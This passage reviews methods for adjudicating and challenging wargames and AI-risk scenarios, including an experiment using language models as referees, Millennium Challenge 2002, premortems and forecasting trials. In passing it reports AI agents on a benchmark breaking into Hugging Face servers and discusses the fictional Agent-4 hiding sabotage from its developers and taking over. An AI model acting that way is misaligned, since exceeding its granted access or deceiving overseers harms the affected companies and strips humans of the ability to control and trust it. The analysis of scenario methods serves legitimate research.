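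Mouat also describes voting without dice, using cards that read "agree", "disagree" and "not sure". Unlike an umpire's ruling, the votes can indicate how divisive a result is. When a vote is close, many "not sure" cards suggest that the result is marginal and few people care about it, while very few suggest a divisive result, which another player might exploit by arguing for a backlash.

### The referee as the dominant player

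Stephen Downes-Martin, who also worked on wargaming at the Naval War College, argues in *Adjudication* (2013) that most of the field wrongly treats referees as impartial controllers, when they are really the "dominant players". Each ruling creates the situation in which everyone else makes their next decision. If the referee rules that Agent-4's sabotage goes unnoticed, the committee never gets to vote on shutting it down. An honest referee who wants no particular ending would have the same effect if they were mistaken about how easily people can catch a deceptive AI.

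This matters less in a game that teaches officers about a kind of battle armies have often fought, because experience and data limit the referee's errors. Downes-Martin is concerned with new problems, such as information warfare or a regional nuclear war, where people know little and play to learn more. The common methods give unreliable results for these problems, and he blames this partly on the belief in impartial referees and partly on designers who treat the players' decisions as the main product of the game. An analyst learns little from a decision to attack if the player was responding to a doubtful ruling, but may still learn from the player's reasons what the player thought the attack would achieve and which facts would have changed the plan.

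The referee may not be dominant in every game. Referees can't rule on moves that nobody makes, and rigid rules leave them little to decide, though whoever wrote the rules then has much of the same power. Burns and colleagues tell designers to choose whether the player, the adjudicator or the analyst should be dominant, according to the game's purpose. But for games about advanced AI, Downes-Martin's argument seems right. Nobody has seen an AI company lose control of a system like Agent-4, so a referee deciding what happens next has little to go on except their own theory of AI risk. A game that ends in disaster is therefore weak evidence for that theory.

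Weuve and colleagues collected the reasons wargames miss their objectives, which they call "pathologies". The one that matters most for rulings is the *hand wave*, which Rubel describes. Umpires judge an action too broadly to notice a difficulty, so they allow something that breaks the rules or the laws of physics, or that nobody has shown to be possible. Rubel's example is a brigade of marines joining up at sea with equipment stored on other ships. Nobody had demonstrated this, and umpires who allow it may not have calculated the logistics. In a game about AI, a hand wave might let a player have "a million robots by Christmas" without anyone asking which factories would make them.

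Hand waves can be legitimate, since a game about future technology has to assume capabilities that don't exist yet, and a game about AGI has to assume many. Rubel warns that people lose track of these assumptions. The senior officials who read the final report usually can't tell which results depend on a hand wave, and may base important decisions on one.

Time limits cause a related problem. A professional wargame has to finish on schedule because the players' time is expensive. When play runs late, the director often skips ahead to a later phase. The umpires then have to assume what the players would have decided in between, and the game becomes what Rubel calls "a sort of story told by the umpires". Games that try to cover a year or more of AI progress in an afternoon are especially prone to this. Sponsors can also want a particular ending, and a control team can impose it. Critics said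 this happened in the Millennium Challenge exercise of 2002, when the control team refloated a sunken American fleet.

### Remedies

Rubel's solution to the hand wave is for the game director to insist that umpires record the major assumptions behind their rulings. An analyst who later finds that the failed cyberattack decided the game can then look up why the umpire ruled that it failed. If the umpire wrote "assumed that the US had no agents inside the site", the analyst can ask an expert about that assumption or run the game again without it. The record helps other people find bad rulings, but it doesn't make the rulings any better, and keeping it takes time that umpires are already short of.

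*Thumb on the scale* (Epstein, 2026) brings together several other remedies that wargamers use. A UK Ministry of Defence handbook on influence wargaming recommends rotating the adjudicators, having them state how confident they are in each ruling, and having a red team challenge the rulings. It also suggests using several techniques to settle the same question and seeing where the answers agree. Rotation prevents one person's theory from shaping a whole game, but it probably also makes the rulings less consistent, since the same move may succeed under one adjudicator and fail under another.

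A panel reduces the influence of any one member's quirks, but agreement among its members is weak evidence if they all learned from the same sources. Epstein gives an example from a separate test of AI systems on Australian medical policy, in which eight systems gave the same wrong answer to one question. An AI auditing the answer key also accepted that answer, even though the original document contradicted it.

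Downes-Martin's remedy is to treat the referees as players and analyse their behaviour in the same way. An analyst would ask the referee, as well as the person playing the president, what they believed at the time and what would have changed their mind. The analyst could also give the same move to another referee and see whether it still succeeds. AI referees can go back over hundreds of old moves, which human referees rarely have time to do.

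### Replaying 378 rulings

Daniel Epstein founded the Long Game Project, a consultancy that runs wargames and tabletop exercises. He had different referees rule on the same moves in one of its exercises, in which an AI acts as referee. Other researchers have used language models as players, but here the players followed a fixed script so that only the rulings could change.

The exercise starts from an incident in July 2026, when AI agents working on an OpenAI benchmark broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The exercise is about what investigators could later prove about the agents' intentions. Seven roles, including the AI company, a regulator and the next generation of agents, act over six turns, each representing a month. Epstein used nine games, one for each combination of three standards of evidence and three sequences of dice rolls. Each game had 42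 actions, making 378 in total.

Every action came with the player's own estimate of its chance of success and a list of reasons for and against. In the original games, a rulebook turned the estimate into a difficulty from 1 to 20:

difficulty = (100 − claimed percentage) / 5, rounded, + 1

The action succeeded if the roll of a twenty-sided die plus a bonus was at least as high as the difficulty. The bonus was the number of reasons for minus the number against, limited to 3 in either direction, plus any adjustment for the player's resources.

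In Epstein's worked example, a player claims a 60% chance, which gives a difficulty of 40/5 + 1 = 9. The die shows 10 and the bonus is 2, so the total is 12 and the action succeeds. Epstein then gave the same action and roll to Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro as a free judge, which could set any difficulty. It set the difficulty at 12 and gave no bonus, so the roll of 10 was too low and the action failed.

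These rulings are easier to compare as odds. With a difficulty of 9 and a bonus of 2, a move succeeds on any roll from 7 to 20, which is a 70% chance. With a difficulty of 12 and no bonus, it succeeds only on a roll from 12 to 20, which is a 45% chance. The two rulings give different outcomes only when the die lands between 7 and 11, which happens a quarter of the time, so counting changed outcomes will miss many disagreements about the odds.

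Epstein compared the rulebook with three other methods. In the semi-rigid method, judges started from the rulebook's number and could adjust it within limits if they gave a reason. In the free method, judges set the difficulty themselves and treated the player's estimate as only a claim. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Anthropic's Opus 5 each judged all 378 actions under both methods, and later judged them all again. In the estimative method, four models from different developers ruled separately, and Epstein took the median of the odds their rulings implied.

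| Method and judge | Outcomes that differed from the rulebook's | Net change in successes | Outcomes that changed when the same judge ruled again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semi-rigid, Opus 5 | 19 | −13 | 2.9% |
| Semi-rigid, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | +8 | 6.1% |
| Free, Opus 5 | 47 | +9 | 15.9% |
| Free, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 44 | −20 | 13.5% |
| Panel of four | 40 | +8 | Not repeated |

The last column has the clearest result. When a judge ruled again on the same actions with the same dice, about 3 to 6% of outcomes changed under the semi-rigid method and 14 to 16% under free judgement. Epstein expected a difference in this direction, since a judge who starts from a given number has less room to vary. The semi-rigid judges did more than copy the rulebook. Opus 5 kept the rulebook's difficulty in only 16% of its semi-rigid rulings, yet it was the more consistent of the two judges under that method.

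Replacing Opus 5 with Gemini as the judge changed outcomes only about 3 percentage points more often than the judges' own inconsistency would, and nine games are too few to be sure of even that difference. For repeatable rulings, the choice of method seems to matter more than the choice of model.

An organiser who checked only the success rate could easily miss all of this and conclude that the panel and the rulebook agreed. The panel changed 40 of the rulebook's outcomes, more than one in ten, turning 24 failures into successes and 16 successes into failures. The total number of successes therefore rose by only 8, from 271 to 279, or from 72% to 74% of all actions.

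Two of the warning signs that wargamers rely on also failed. Mouat treats the spread of a group's estimates as useful information, and Epstein had predicted that outcomes would change more often where the panel was more divided, but there was almost no relationship (a correlation of 0.02). The panel could also answer "not sure", but never did in 1,511 individual rulings. Human panels might do better, but organisers using AI judges shouldn't take the judges' agreement or confidence to mean that a ruling is safe.

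Changed rulings matter most when they change a conclusion. Epstein worked out how often each of the original exercise's four published findings would have appeared under the other judges. One finding, that the next generation of agents takes up its predecessors' work, appeared in six of the nine games under the rulebook and in all nine under the panel. Only 15 of the 378 rulings were relevant to it, and its frequency changed every time a judge ruled again. Another finding, that the actors adopt a condition on releasing future agents, depended on 190 rulings. It appeared in all nine games on every judge's first run, and in eight on one of the repeats.

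Epstein suggests counting the rulings behind a conclusion before arguing about how good the referee was. This is easy and sensible, although four findings can't establish a general rule. How close each ruling was also matters, since a finding that rested on only 11 rulings never changed by more than one game. The same count is useful for written scenarios such as *AI 2027*, in which humanity's survival depends on a single committee vote.

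The experiment can't show which rulings were right, as Epstein emphasises, because nobody knows what the real chances were. The rulebook is perfect by the measure in the last column of the table, since it gives the same answer every time. But it starts with the player's own odds and adds a bonus for the player's reasons, which the player had presumably already considered when estimating those odds. The players claimed an average chance of 58.5%, and the rulebook raised it to 74.3%. In a live game, competitive players would soon learn to claim 90%. If the rule is too generous, repeating the game won't reveal the error, because the rule will be too generous every time. Rerunning RAND's model would likewise never have corrected the figure for aircraft at night.

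However, the rule may not be too generous. The free judges didn't have to start from the players' estimates, and they still gave average odds of 67% to 77%. The players' estimates may have been too low, or well-written arguments may have raised the models' estimates.

The evidence is also narrow. All nine games came from one exercise and reused much of the same text, and the judges saw less of the game than a human umpire would. The players followed a script, so a changed ruling never led to a different next move. In a live game, different rulings would lead to different moves, and the stories could diverge much more than these figures suggest. Epstein plans to have two human wargamers rule on 40 of the actions without seeing the models' answers. That would show whether the models rule as experts do, but not whether the rulings are accurate, because the experts have never seen most of these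 events happen either.

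## Red teams and other ways of challenging a scenario

Even an excellent referee can't make up for an adversary who plays badly or correct a mistake that everyone in the room shares. Red teams can help with both problems, by playing the adversary inside a game or by challenging the reasoning from outside. With *AI 2027*, one red team might play Agent-4 trying to hide its sabotage, while another might argue that Agent-4 would probably not have the goals it has in the scenario.

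Players have to work within the rules, so if the rules make stealing model weights too easy, a successful theft is weak evidence about real security. An outside critic can challenge the rules, but never has to carry out a plan against an opponent who is trying to stop it. Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine general, acted as both player and critic in a single exercise, which became the standard example of how a red team's success can be wasted.

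### Millennium Challenge 2002

US Joint Forces Command ran the exercise in July and August 2002. According to the command's *Millennium Challenge 2002 Final Report*, it involved more than 13,500 military personnel at 25 locations and combined live forces with computer simulations. The command wanted to assess "rapid decisive operations", a concept for winning wars quickly through better information and coordination. In the scenario, set in 2007, Van Riper played a rogue general in a Gulf country (Red) who faced American forces (Blue).

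Van Riper expected Blue to intercept his communications, so he sent his most sensitive orders by courier and had airfield towers signal to aircraft with lights. Blue issued an ultimatum, rejected his attempts to negotiate and moved more ships into the Gulf. He concluded that an attack was coming and struck first. His forces, some of them firing from commercial ships, defeated the simulated battle group in ten minutes, according to the National Security Archive (2024).

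The exercise's controllers set most of this result aside, as Van Riper described in a report to his superiors, *Opposition Force Senior Mentor's Observations of Millennium Challenge 2002* (2002). A retired naval officer with 30 years' experience in surface warfare had calculated from the simulated hits that Blue's losses included major warships and four amphibious ships. The controllers ruled that Blue had lost only four ships, none of them major warships or amphibious ships. Van Riper wrote that they had based their figure on the "minimal ships needed to enable Blue JTF [joint task force] to continue the exercise".

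From 29 July, the exercise director sent instructions to Red's forces without going through Van Riper. The controllers had Red turn on its air-defence radars so that Blue could find and destroy them, and planned to switch off any that survived. When Blue couldn't gather enough force to take four islands, the controllers scripted a surrender on two of them. Blue also failed to find Red's general, so the controllers scripted his location each day until his planned death on 9 August.

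Van Riper rated how much each intervention would distort the assessment. He thought some hardly mattered, such as simulated news coverage that favoured Blue. His most serious complaint was that after 29 July Blue no longer faced a "thinking and adaptive" enemy who could win. He also objected that Blue's commander had presented a planned special-forces raid as evidence that a new intelligence database worked, when the controllers had given Blue the information directly and tied the raid to the database afterwards.

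General Kernan, who led the command, gave the command's reasons at a press briefing, *Gen. Kernan And Maj. Gen. Cash Discuss Millennium Challenge's Lessons Learned* (2002). He acknowledged that Red had sunk the fleet, but said that the real ships had to stay in fixed training lanes and the simulation copied their positions, which put the simulated fleet just off the coast instead of over the horizon. The staff had also switched off the simulated ships' self-defence systems because they kept attacking commercial traffic. The navy complained that it would never fight that way.

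Using live forces also limited the schedule. The command had the transport aircraft for only 36 hours, so it refused to let Van Riper use chemical weapons, which would have forced the troops to wait until the landing area was safe. Kernan thought Van Riper was judging an experiment as if it were an ordinary exercise, partly because Van Riper had not wanted to know about the controllers' constraints. He had cut himself off from the controllers' data and Blue's, presumably so that nobody could accuse him of cheating.

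Some of Kernan's reasons are good. The ships' positions probably did make the fleet easier to sink, although at least one fault in the simulation mattered little. Blue's missiles could not shoot down air-launched missiles, but when the naval expert removed every hit by such a missile, only one more ship survived. Restarting was also sensible, because stopping in the first week would have wasted the troops' time, and commanders could still practise planning an operation from the air. But the command's controllers had taken over the enemy's decisions, so the command could no longer learn whether its concept would defeat an enemy who adapts.

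Kernan denied that anyone had fixed the conclusions in advance, and he held back two of the four main concepts as not ready. However, the command's analysis plan defined success as the "validation, refinement, modification, and/or revision" of rapid decisive operations, and did not list rejection as a successful outcome. Micah Zenko, writing for War on the Rocks, warns that most accounts of the exercise rely on Van Riper's view, and puts much of the blame on demands from Congress, misunderstood objectives and unclear lines of authority.

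### Assigned and sincere dissent

The oldest form of red team outside a game is the *devil's advocate*, someone whose job is to argue against what the group favours. The Catholic Church created the role in 1587 to test candidates for sainthood. In a related method, *dialectical inquiry*, the critic must also argue for an alternative. A devil's advocate for *AI 2027* might argue that AI research won't speed up as sharply as the scenario describes, while a critic using dialectical inquiry would also have to describe a scenario with slower progress.

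The psychologist Charlan Nemeth doubted that a group could get the benefits of disagreement by assigning someone to disagree. She described two experiments in Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018). In the first, groups of four sat behind partitions and used computers to discuss how much compensation an injured person should receive. All the participants favoured a low sum. The experimenters wrote the messages each participant saw, and in some groups these included a dissenter's arguments for a high sum. Some participants believed the dissenter was sincere, while others knew that the experimenter had asked for the arguments.

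The arguments were identical, but people who thought the dissent was sincere then considered both sides, while those who faced a devil's advocate thought of more reasons to support their original view.

Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001), in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, compared sincere dissent with three kinds of devil's advocate: one whose own view was unknown, one known to disagree with the assigned argument, and one known to believe it. Participants then suggested solutions to a management problem. Only those who faced sincere dissent produced more solutions, and theirs were also more creative. Even a devil's advocate known to believe the argument had no significant effect. In every version, the dissenter was an accomplice typing from the same script, so the benefit depended on what participants believed about the dissenter. Nemeth's explanation is that people engage less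 with someone playing a part, because they can't change that person's mind.

These experiments measured thoughts and ideas, not whether a group reached the right answer. Brian Waddell, Michael Roberto and Sukki Yoon tested that with a murder mystery in which each group member had a clue the others lacked. In some groups, they asked one member to act as devil's advocate by questioning assumptions and encouraging the others to think differently (Roberto, 2012). Their paper *Uncovering hidden profiles* reported that these groups made better decisions than groups that simply talked, though with more personal conflict.

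Both results could be right. The mystery groups already had all the clues between them, and an assigned sceptic can get people to share what they know. A group deciding whether Agent-4 would deceive its developers can't settle the question by pooling what its members know. It probably needs to take an unfamiliar view seriously, and Nemeth's results suggest this is easier when someone present actually holds that view. Offering $2,500 for a rival scenario, as Kokotajlo and colleagues did, was a cheap way to find such people.

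None of these experiments tested a red team that was trying to win. Van Riper was also playing a role, but that gave Blue no reason to ignore his missiles.

### The premortem

In a *premortem*, a method popularised by the psychologist Gary Klein, everyone in the group criticises the plan. The leader explains the plan and then announces that it has failed spectacularly. Officials planning a joint pause in AI development with China might hear, "It is 2029, and the pause has collapsed." Each person privately writes down every reason they can think of for the failure, including those they would normally be too polite to mention. They take turns reading out one reason at a time, and the leader uses the list to improve the plan.

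In a premortem, the leader has already declared the plan a failure, so nobody has to seem disloyal by criticising it. In *Performing a Project Premortem*, Klein describes a team that was building software for planning air campaigns. During the premortem, a member who had been silent until then pointed out that the software wouldn't run properly on laptops in the field. The developers turned out to have a shortcut they had been reluctant to mention.

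Collins's *The premortem* shows that the evidence for the method is thinner than its popularity suggests. In a 1989 study, people who imagined that an event had already happened listed about 30% more reasons for it, but nobody checked whether the reasons were any good. Klein cited the study as finding that people became 30% better at correctly identifying the reasons.

Later studies measured how premortems affect confidence. In 2010, Veinott and colleagues had 178 students assess a plan for a lockdown during a flu epidemic. A premortem reduced their confidence about twice as much as listing pros and cons or listing only cons did. Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott found a similar effect in *Premortem* (2020), where 53 students assessed a university's plan for responding to a security breach. The premortem lowered confidence more than imagining success or doing an unrelated task did. But lower confidence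 is only an improvement if people were already too confident, and neither study showed that they were.

In 2016, Gallop and colleagues ran the best available test of the premortem. They randomly assigned 101 experienced programme managers and engineers to teams of four to six, and trained each team in either the premortem or ordinary brainstorming. Every team had 45 minutes to find the risks in a plan to fit a torpedo with a new kind of fuse that would set it off near a target instead of on contact. A panel of senior academics scored the answers without knowing which method each team had used.

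The premortem teams found more risks that the panel considered both creative and plausible, and suggested more effective changes to the plan. Because the torpedo project was based on a real case, the panel could also look for serious problems that the original planners had missed, and the premortem teams found more of those too. This is better evidence than a change in confidence, because the real project's history provides a check beyond the judges' opinions. But the 101 participants formed only about 20 teams, all working on the same case. A premortem on a treaty about advanced AI would have no such history to check the risks against.

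Finding a risk doesn't guarantee that anyone will act on it. *Premortems in Game Development Teams* (Roose, Lehman and Veinott, 2023) followed ten teams through year-long computer game projects. On average, each team listed about 18 reasons its project might fail and almost 17 remedies. Excessive complexity was one of the main worries, but few teams scaled back their designs.

### Analysis of competing hypotheses

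Intelligence analysts use a more formal method, the *analysis of competing hypotheses*, to avoid fixing on one explanation too soon. They make a table with a column for each hypothesis and a row for each piece of evidence. They rate how well each piece fits each hypothesis, from −2 (highly inconsistent) to 2 (highly consistent), and remove evidence that fits all the hypotheses equally well. They then add up only the negative ratings, and the hypothesis with the least evidence against it ranks first.

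Suppose OpenBrain's safety team wants to know whether Agent-4 is sabotaging its work or just making mistakes. Five pieces of evidence score 2, 2, 2, 2 and −2 for sabotage, and 0, 0, 1, 0 and −1 for mistakes. The method adds up only the negative scores, which gives −2 for sabotage and −1 for mistakes. It therefore ranks mistakes first, even though four of the five pieces fit sabotage very well. This rule borrows from the idea that evidence can refute a theory but never prove it. That idea holds for universal claims like "all swans are white", which one black swan refutes, but a single observation rarely settles whether a particular AI is sabotaging a particular project.

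In *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy*, Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018) tested the method on 50 British intelligence analysts. They randomly assigned 25 to learn and use it, while the other 25 worked however they liked. The analysts all estimated how likely a man from a fictional region was to belong to each of four tribes. They knew each tribe's share of the population and how common each of 12 characteristics was among its members, such as speaking a certain language. The researchers could therefore calculate the correct probabilities, which were 8%, 15%, 46% and 31%.

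The trained analysts' estimates were off by an average of 26 percentage points, compared with 21 for the others. The difference wasn't statistically significant, so the study doesn't establish that the method does harm, but it gives no sign of a benefit. The trained group was much better at judging which characteristics were informative, but this didn't improve their estimates. Both groups' probabilities also added up to far more than 100%, averaging 177% in the trained group and 154% in the other.

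Mandel and colleagues then statistically adjusted each analyst's estimates to add up to 100%. For example, estimates of 20%, 30%, 40% and 30% would become 15%, 25%, 35% and 25%. The adjustment reduced the average error across both groups from 23 points to 15. Averaging the adjusted estimates of all 50 analysts reduced it to 9, a total cut of 61%.

Much of that improvement required no knowledge of the evidence. Averaging random answers reduced error by a comparable amount, because averaging pulls every estimate towards 25%. Someone who answered 25% for each tribe would have been off by 13.5 points, less than either group of analysts. The average of the 50 analysts still contained some information, since it ranked the tribes better as it included more analysts, and averages of random answers didn't.

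The test was also simpler than real intelligence work, where nobody supplies exact percentages and the true explanation may not be on the list. Mandel and colleagues saw no reason the method would do better with less clear evidence. A team judging a scenario could still use the table to record its evidence, but before trusting the ranking it should collect probabilities from each member separately, adjust each set to total 100%, and average them.

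### Scenario scrutiny

The AI Futures Project, which produced *AI 2027*, uses scenarios to look for weaknesses in policies. In October 2025, its *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* challenged people with a policy proposal to write a plausible story in which it makes the world better. The writer keeps asking "what happens next?" Someone who proposes beating China to AGI, for example, has to explain what the US would do with its lead before China caught up. The writer might have to choose between sabotaging Chinese projects, striking a deal and doing nothing, and the goal of beating China gives no guidance on which to choose.

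The writer also checks whether every actor is following its incentives. The project calls this asking whether the world is "in equilibrium", meaning that each actor has already done whatever best serves its interests, given its constraints and the others' actions. If two countries are racing towards AGI and then sign a treaty to stop, each may still want to cheat. If a secret training run is worth $10 billion to a country that gets away with it and costs the country $30 billion if inspectors find it, cheating pays on average whenever the chance of detection is below 25%. If both countries keep their word in the scenario, the writer has to explain how inspectors would detect cheating more often than that.

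The team ran into this problem while writing a new scenario, in which they wanted the US and China to agree to pause development before either had an AI that could outperform the best human programmers. They realised that a robust agreement would be much harder without technology to verify it, and much of that technology didn't exist. They added an "Operation Warp Speed for Verification" earlier in the story and gave such work higher priority in their policy recommendations. Someone arguing for a pause in general terms could easily have missed that research on verification has to begin well before anyone signs.

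The project treats passing the test as necessary but not sufficient, like having a blueprint for a builder who wants a contract. It also acknowledges several drawbacks. Readers may argue over details that don't matter, since a story doesn't show which details its conclusion depends on. Writers can gain illusory confidence by writing out a story while remaining confused about the parts they skipped. They may also anchor on one future and choose policies that work only there, especially since people tend to judge easily imagined events more likely. The project therefore recommends outside reviewers and several scenarios with different starting points.

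A reader objected in the comments that leaders often don't follow incentives, citing Donald Trump's tariffs and inconsistent export controls, which seemed to the reader to owe more to ego or whim than to national interest. The reader argued that a public insult from Xi Jinping would barely change America's incentives but could greatly change its policy. A note in the project had already partly addressed this objection by allowing for ignorance and failures of coordination, as long as the author makes the reasons explicit.

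The objection is a good reason not to use the incentive test to predict what a particular president will do, but the test is still useful for finding policies that depend on unexplained good behaviour. A treaty that would collapse as soon as one side acted selfishly is fragile even if today's leaders are generous. An author could also rerun the story with a leader who acts out of pride to see whether the treaty survives that too.

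A more serious weakness is that the person proposing a policy usually also writes the story that tests it. A skilled writer can make many bad policies work on paper, and a critic can make a good one fail by choosing an unfavourable world. The project argues, for instance, that making AI companies legally liable for harm would do little in the world of *AI 2027*, where OpenBrain must either keep using Agent-4 or lose its lead, but accepts that liability might work better if the main danger were people misusing AI.

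### What makes a red team independent

Authors who pick their own critics tend to choose people who share their assumptions, even without meaning to. There are exceptions, such as Kernan, who said he had brought in Van Riper precisely because Van Riper was controversial. But outsiders can't easily tell whether a sponsor wants a real critic or an endorsement, so it is better for someone with no stake in the conclusion to choose. For *AI 2027*, that might mean letting a prominent sceptic of fast AI progress name half the reviewers.

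Critics also need some power over the result. Van Riper could sink the fleet but couldn't make the controllers accept the loss, which shows how much control a referee can have over a game. Authors can limit their own discretion by agreeing beforehand which findings would force a change. For example, a team proposing a pause could promise to revise its plan if the red team found a way to train a powerful model without inspectors noticing. If organisers have to restart a game, they can report the first result alongside the second.

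Finally, readers need to see the objections. Van Riper complained to the press in 2002, but his report was classified. Nate Jones, then at the National Security Archive, requested it in 2013 and waited eleven years for a partial release, as he recounted in The Spokesman-Review. The command's account of the exercise had been public since 2010. Publishing both accounts together would also have been fairer to Kernan, because readers could have weighed the number of ships Van Riper sank against the position the simulation had put the ships in.

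## Experiments on whether role-play and scenarios improve forecasts and decisions

Good referees and independent red teams can improve a scenario without improving anyone's forecasts or decisions. Psychologists can test for those benefits by comparing people who use scenarios or role-play with people who don't. Their experiments mostly provide evidence against using written scenarios to estimate probabilities. Role-play has done much better, though mainly in tests on fairly ordinary disputes.

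### Why detailed stories seem likely

A story can never be more likely than any one of its parts. For two events A and B,

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A)

and since P(B given A) is at most 1, the product can't exceed P(A). People commit the *conjunction fallacy* when they judge a combination of events more likely than one of the events alone. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published a large set of experiments on it in 1983.

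At a forecasting congress in Istanbul in July 1982, they also questioned 115 people, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other group estimated the chance of both that suspension and a Russian invasion of Poland. The average estimate (a geometric mean) was 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for both events. The forecasters made a smaller mistake of the same kind about a 30% fall in American oil consumption, which they put at 0.22% on its own and 0.36% together with a dramatic rise in oil prices.

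A more charitable explanation is possible, because each forecaster saw only one version and so nobody contradicted themselves. Those who read about Poland may have realised that an invasion could plausibly lead to a break in relations, a possibility the others hadn't considered. If so, the others' estimate was too low, and the extra detail was useful information.

But people also make the mistake when they see both versions side by side. Tversky and Kahneman asked 115 students whether a man picked at random from a health survey was more likely to have had a heart attack, or to have had a heart attack and be over 55. The second option can't be more likely, but 58% chose it. Only 29% made the mistake when the second option was that one man had had a heart attack and a different man was over 55. The students seem to have judged how likely a heart attack is *for* a man over 55, and used that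 as a guide to how likely both things are together. A reader of *AI 2027* could make the same mistake by thinking that the US would very probably retaliate if China stole the weights, and then feeling that theft and retaliation together are very probable.

Adding a motive also makes an act seem more likely. Tversky and Kahneman described a businessman under police investigation and asked students to rank what the police might conclude. When one option was that he had killed an employee, 23% of the students ranked it above his being a drug addict. When the option was that he had killed an employee to stop him talking to the police, 50% ranked it above drug addiction, even though he could have killed an employee for many other reasons. Kokotajlo and colleagues also gave Agent-4 a motive for its sabotage, and some readers may find that takeover more likely than an AI takeover for any reason.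 Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, warned about this in the essay *Conjunction Fallacy*, where he asks readers how many details their favourite futurists add to their predictions.

Two simple changes to the questions made the mistake much rarer. In another version of the heart attack problem, 65% of students gave the combination a higher percentage than the heart attack alone. That share fell to 31% when they first had to estimate how many of the men were over 55, and to 25% when they estimated numbers of men out of 100 instead of percentages. Collins's *Gigerenzer versus Kahneman and Tversky* describes the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer's argument that many such biases can be "made to disappear" by asking about frequencies. A quarter of the students still got it wrong, so "disappear" is too strong here, but the wording is easy to copy. Scenario writers could ask readers to imagine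 100 worlds in which OpenBrain keeps using Agent-4, then estimate in how many Agent-4 takes over, and in how many of those it does so with biological weapons.

Kahneman and Tversky had described a related habit in 1982, the *simulation heuristic*. People judge how likely something is by how easily they can imagine it happening. For example, most people expect a traveller who missed a flight by five minutes to be more upset than one who missed it by half an hour, because it is easier to imagine the first traveller catching it. The heuristic favours events that follow from a single chain of likely steps. It is easy to imagine a treaty on AI being signed, verified and obeyed. The treaty might be just as likely to fail, but if it could fail in thirty ways, each unlikely, no single story of failure will seem convincing. Tversky and Kahneman thought scenarios could stimulate the imagination and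 show that an outcome was feasible, but they objected to using them as the main way of estimating probabilities.

### Experts who imagined too many futures

Consultants often recommend scenarios to reduce overconfidence, on the theory that imagining several futures makes people less sure of the one they think most likely. Philip Tetlock tested this on political experts and reported the results in his book *Expert Political Judgment*, and the economist Bryan Caplan summarised them for Econlib (2006). Tetlock asked the experts to imagine many ways that Canada might break up and many paths for Japan's economy. Before the exercise, their probabilities for the possible outcomes added up to about 100%, as they should. Afterwards, the average expert's probabilities for Canada added up to 158%.

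Suppose, for example, that an expert starts with a 75% chance that Canada stays together and 25% that it breaks up. The expert then imagines three kinds of break-up in detail. Each seems quite plausible, so the expert gives them 35%, 28% and 20%, but forgets to lower the 75%, which brings the total to 158%.

Scaling the intelligence analysts' estimates to total 100% greatly improved them in the trial of competing hypotheses. Here, it would leave a 47% chance that Canada stays together and a 53% chance that it breaks up, so the expert's estimate of a break-up would still have more than doubled without any new evidence. Scaling can't undo the effect of imagining one side in more detail than the other.

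Tetlock's experts also became less accurate, because they raised their probabilities for events that didn't happen. Accuracy fell most for the specialists among the "foxes", Tetlock's name for people who draw on many ideas and usually forecast better. "Hedgehogs", who interpret everything through one big theory, dismissed the strange scenarios and lost less accuracy. This is worrying for AI scenarios, because their most careful readers are often open-minded people who know the subject well.

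However, Tetlock used only two topics, and Canada stayed together. Any exercise that makes people take change more seriously will look bad when little changes. The same exercise might have improved forecasts about the Soviet Union in 1989. The totals of 158% are stronger evidence, because the probabilities should add up to 100% whatever happens.

### Scenario training in a forecasting tournament

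Tetlock later helped run a much larger test with more varied questions. IARPA, a research agency for US intelligence, sponsored a tournament in which teams from several universities competed to forecast world events. Mellers, Ungar and colleagues (2014), in *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*, describe the experiments their team built into it. In the first year, they randomly assigned 1,593 people to scenario training, probability training or no training. They also randomly assigned each person to work alone, alone but seeing the crowd's forecasts, or in a team.

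Each kind of training took about 45 minutes. Scenario training taught people to come up with new futures, consider more possibilities and use decision trees. Probability training taught them to start from how often similar events had happened, to average estimates from several sources, and to watch for common biases.

The table gives average Brier scores for questions that stayed open for at least a month. Mellers and colleagues added up the squared errors for every possible answer, including "no", so their scores range from 0 to 2. Someone who always answered 50% on yes-or-no questions would score 0.5.

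| How people worked | Training | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | None | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.31 |
| Alone | Scenario | 0.41 | 0.40 | 0.29 |
| Alone | Probability | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.29 |
| Alone, seeing the crowd's forecasts | None | 0.42 | 0.39 | 0.30 |
| Alone, seeing the crowd's forecasts | Scenario | 0.39 | 0.38 | 0.28 |
| Alone, seeing the crowd's forecasts | Probability | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.23 |
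| In a team | None | 0.42 | 0.33 | 0.22 |
| In a team | Scenario | 0.36 | 0.33 | 0.24 |
| In a team | Probability | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.19 |

In their main analysis, after adjusting for question difficulty, Mellers and colleagues found that scenario training was better than no training, and probability training was better still. The table suggests that scenario training helped mostly at the start. It lowered the average score across the three ways of working from 0.43 to 0.39 in the first week, but only from 0.28 to 0.27 in the last. Thinking of more possibilities may be most useful before much news has come in. Probability training helped throughout.

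The difference between the two kinds of training is less certain than it looks. In *Developing expert political judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016), first-year forecasters who worked alone and answered more than 30 questions had an average score of 0.42 without training and 0.38 with either kind. But people with training tended to answer fewer questions, so this cutoff may have excluded more of them and made the groups less comparable.

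It is also hard to tell how much of the benefit came from the scenarios. The training included warnings against predicting too much change and against giving probabilities that added up to more than 100%, the mistakes Tetlock's experts had made. Chang and colleagues report that it also covered best and worst cases and how to set a sensible range around an estimate. A scenario exercise with these warnings seems to help forecasters a little, while Tetlock's exercise did harm. The warnings take little effort to add, so anyone using scenarios to estimate probabilities should include them.

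In the second year, the team merged the two courses. By the fourth year, trained forecasters could tick a box to show which principle they had used. Forecasts marked as based on comparison with similar past events had an average score of 0.17, and those marked "wildcards, accidents, and black swans" averaged 0.40. But forecasters chose their own principles, and questions with many precedents are probably easier, so the difference may be due more to the questions than to the method.

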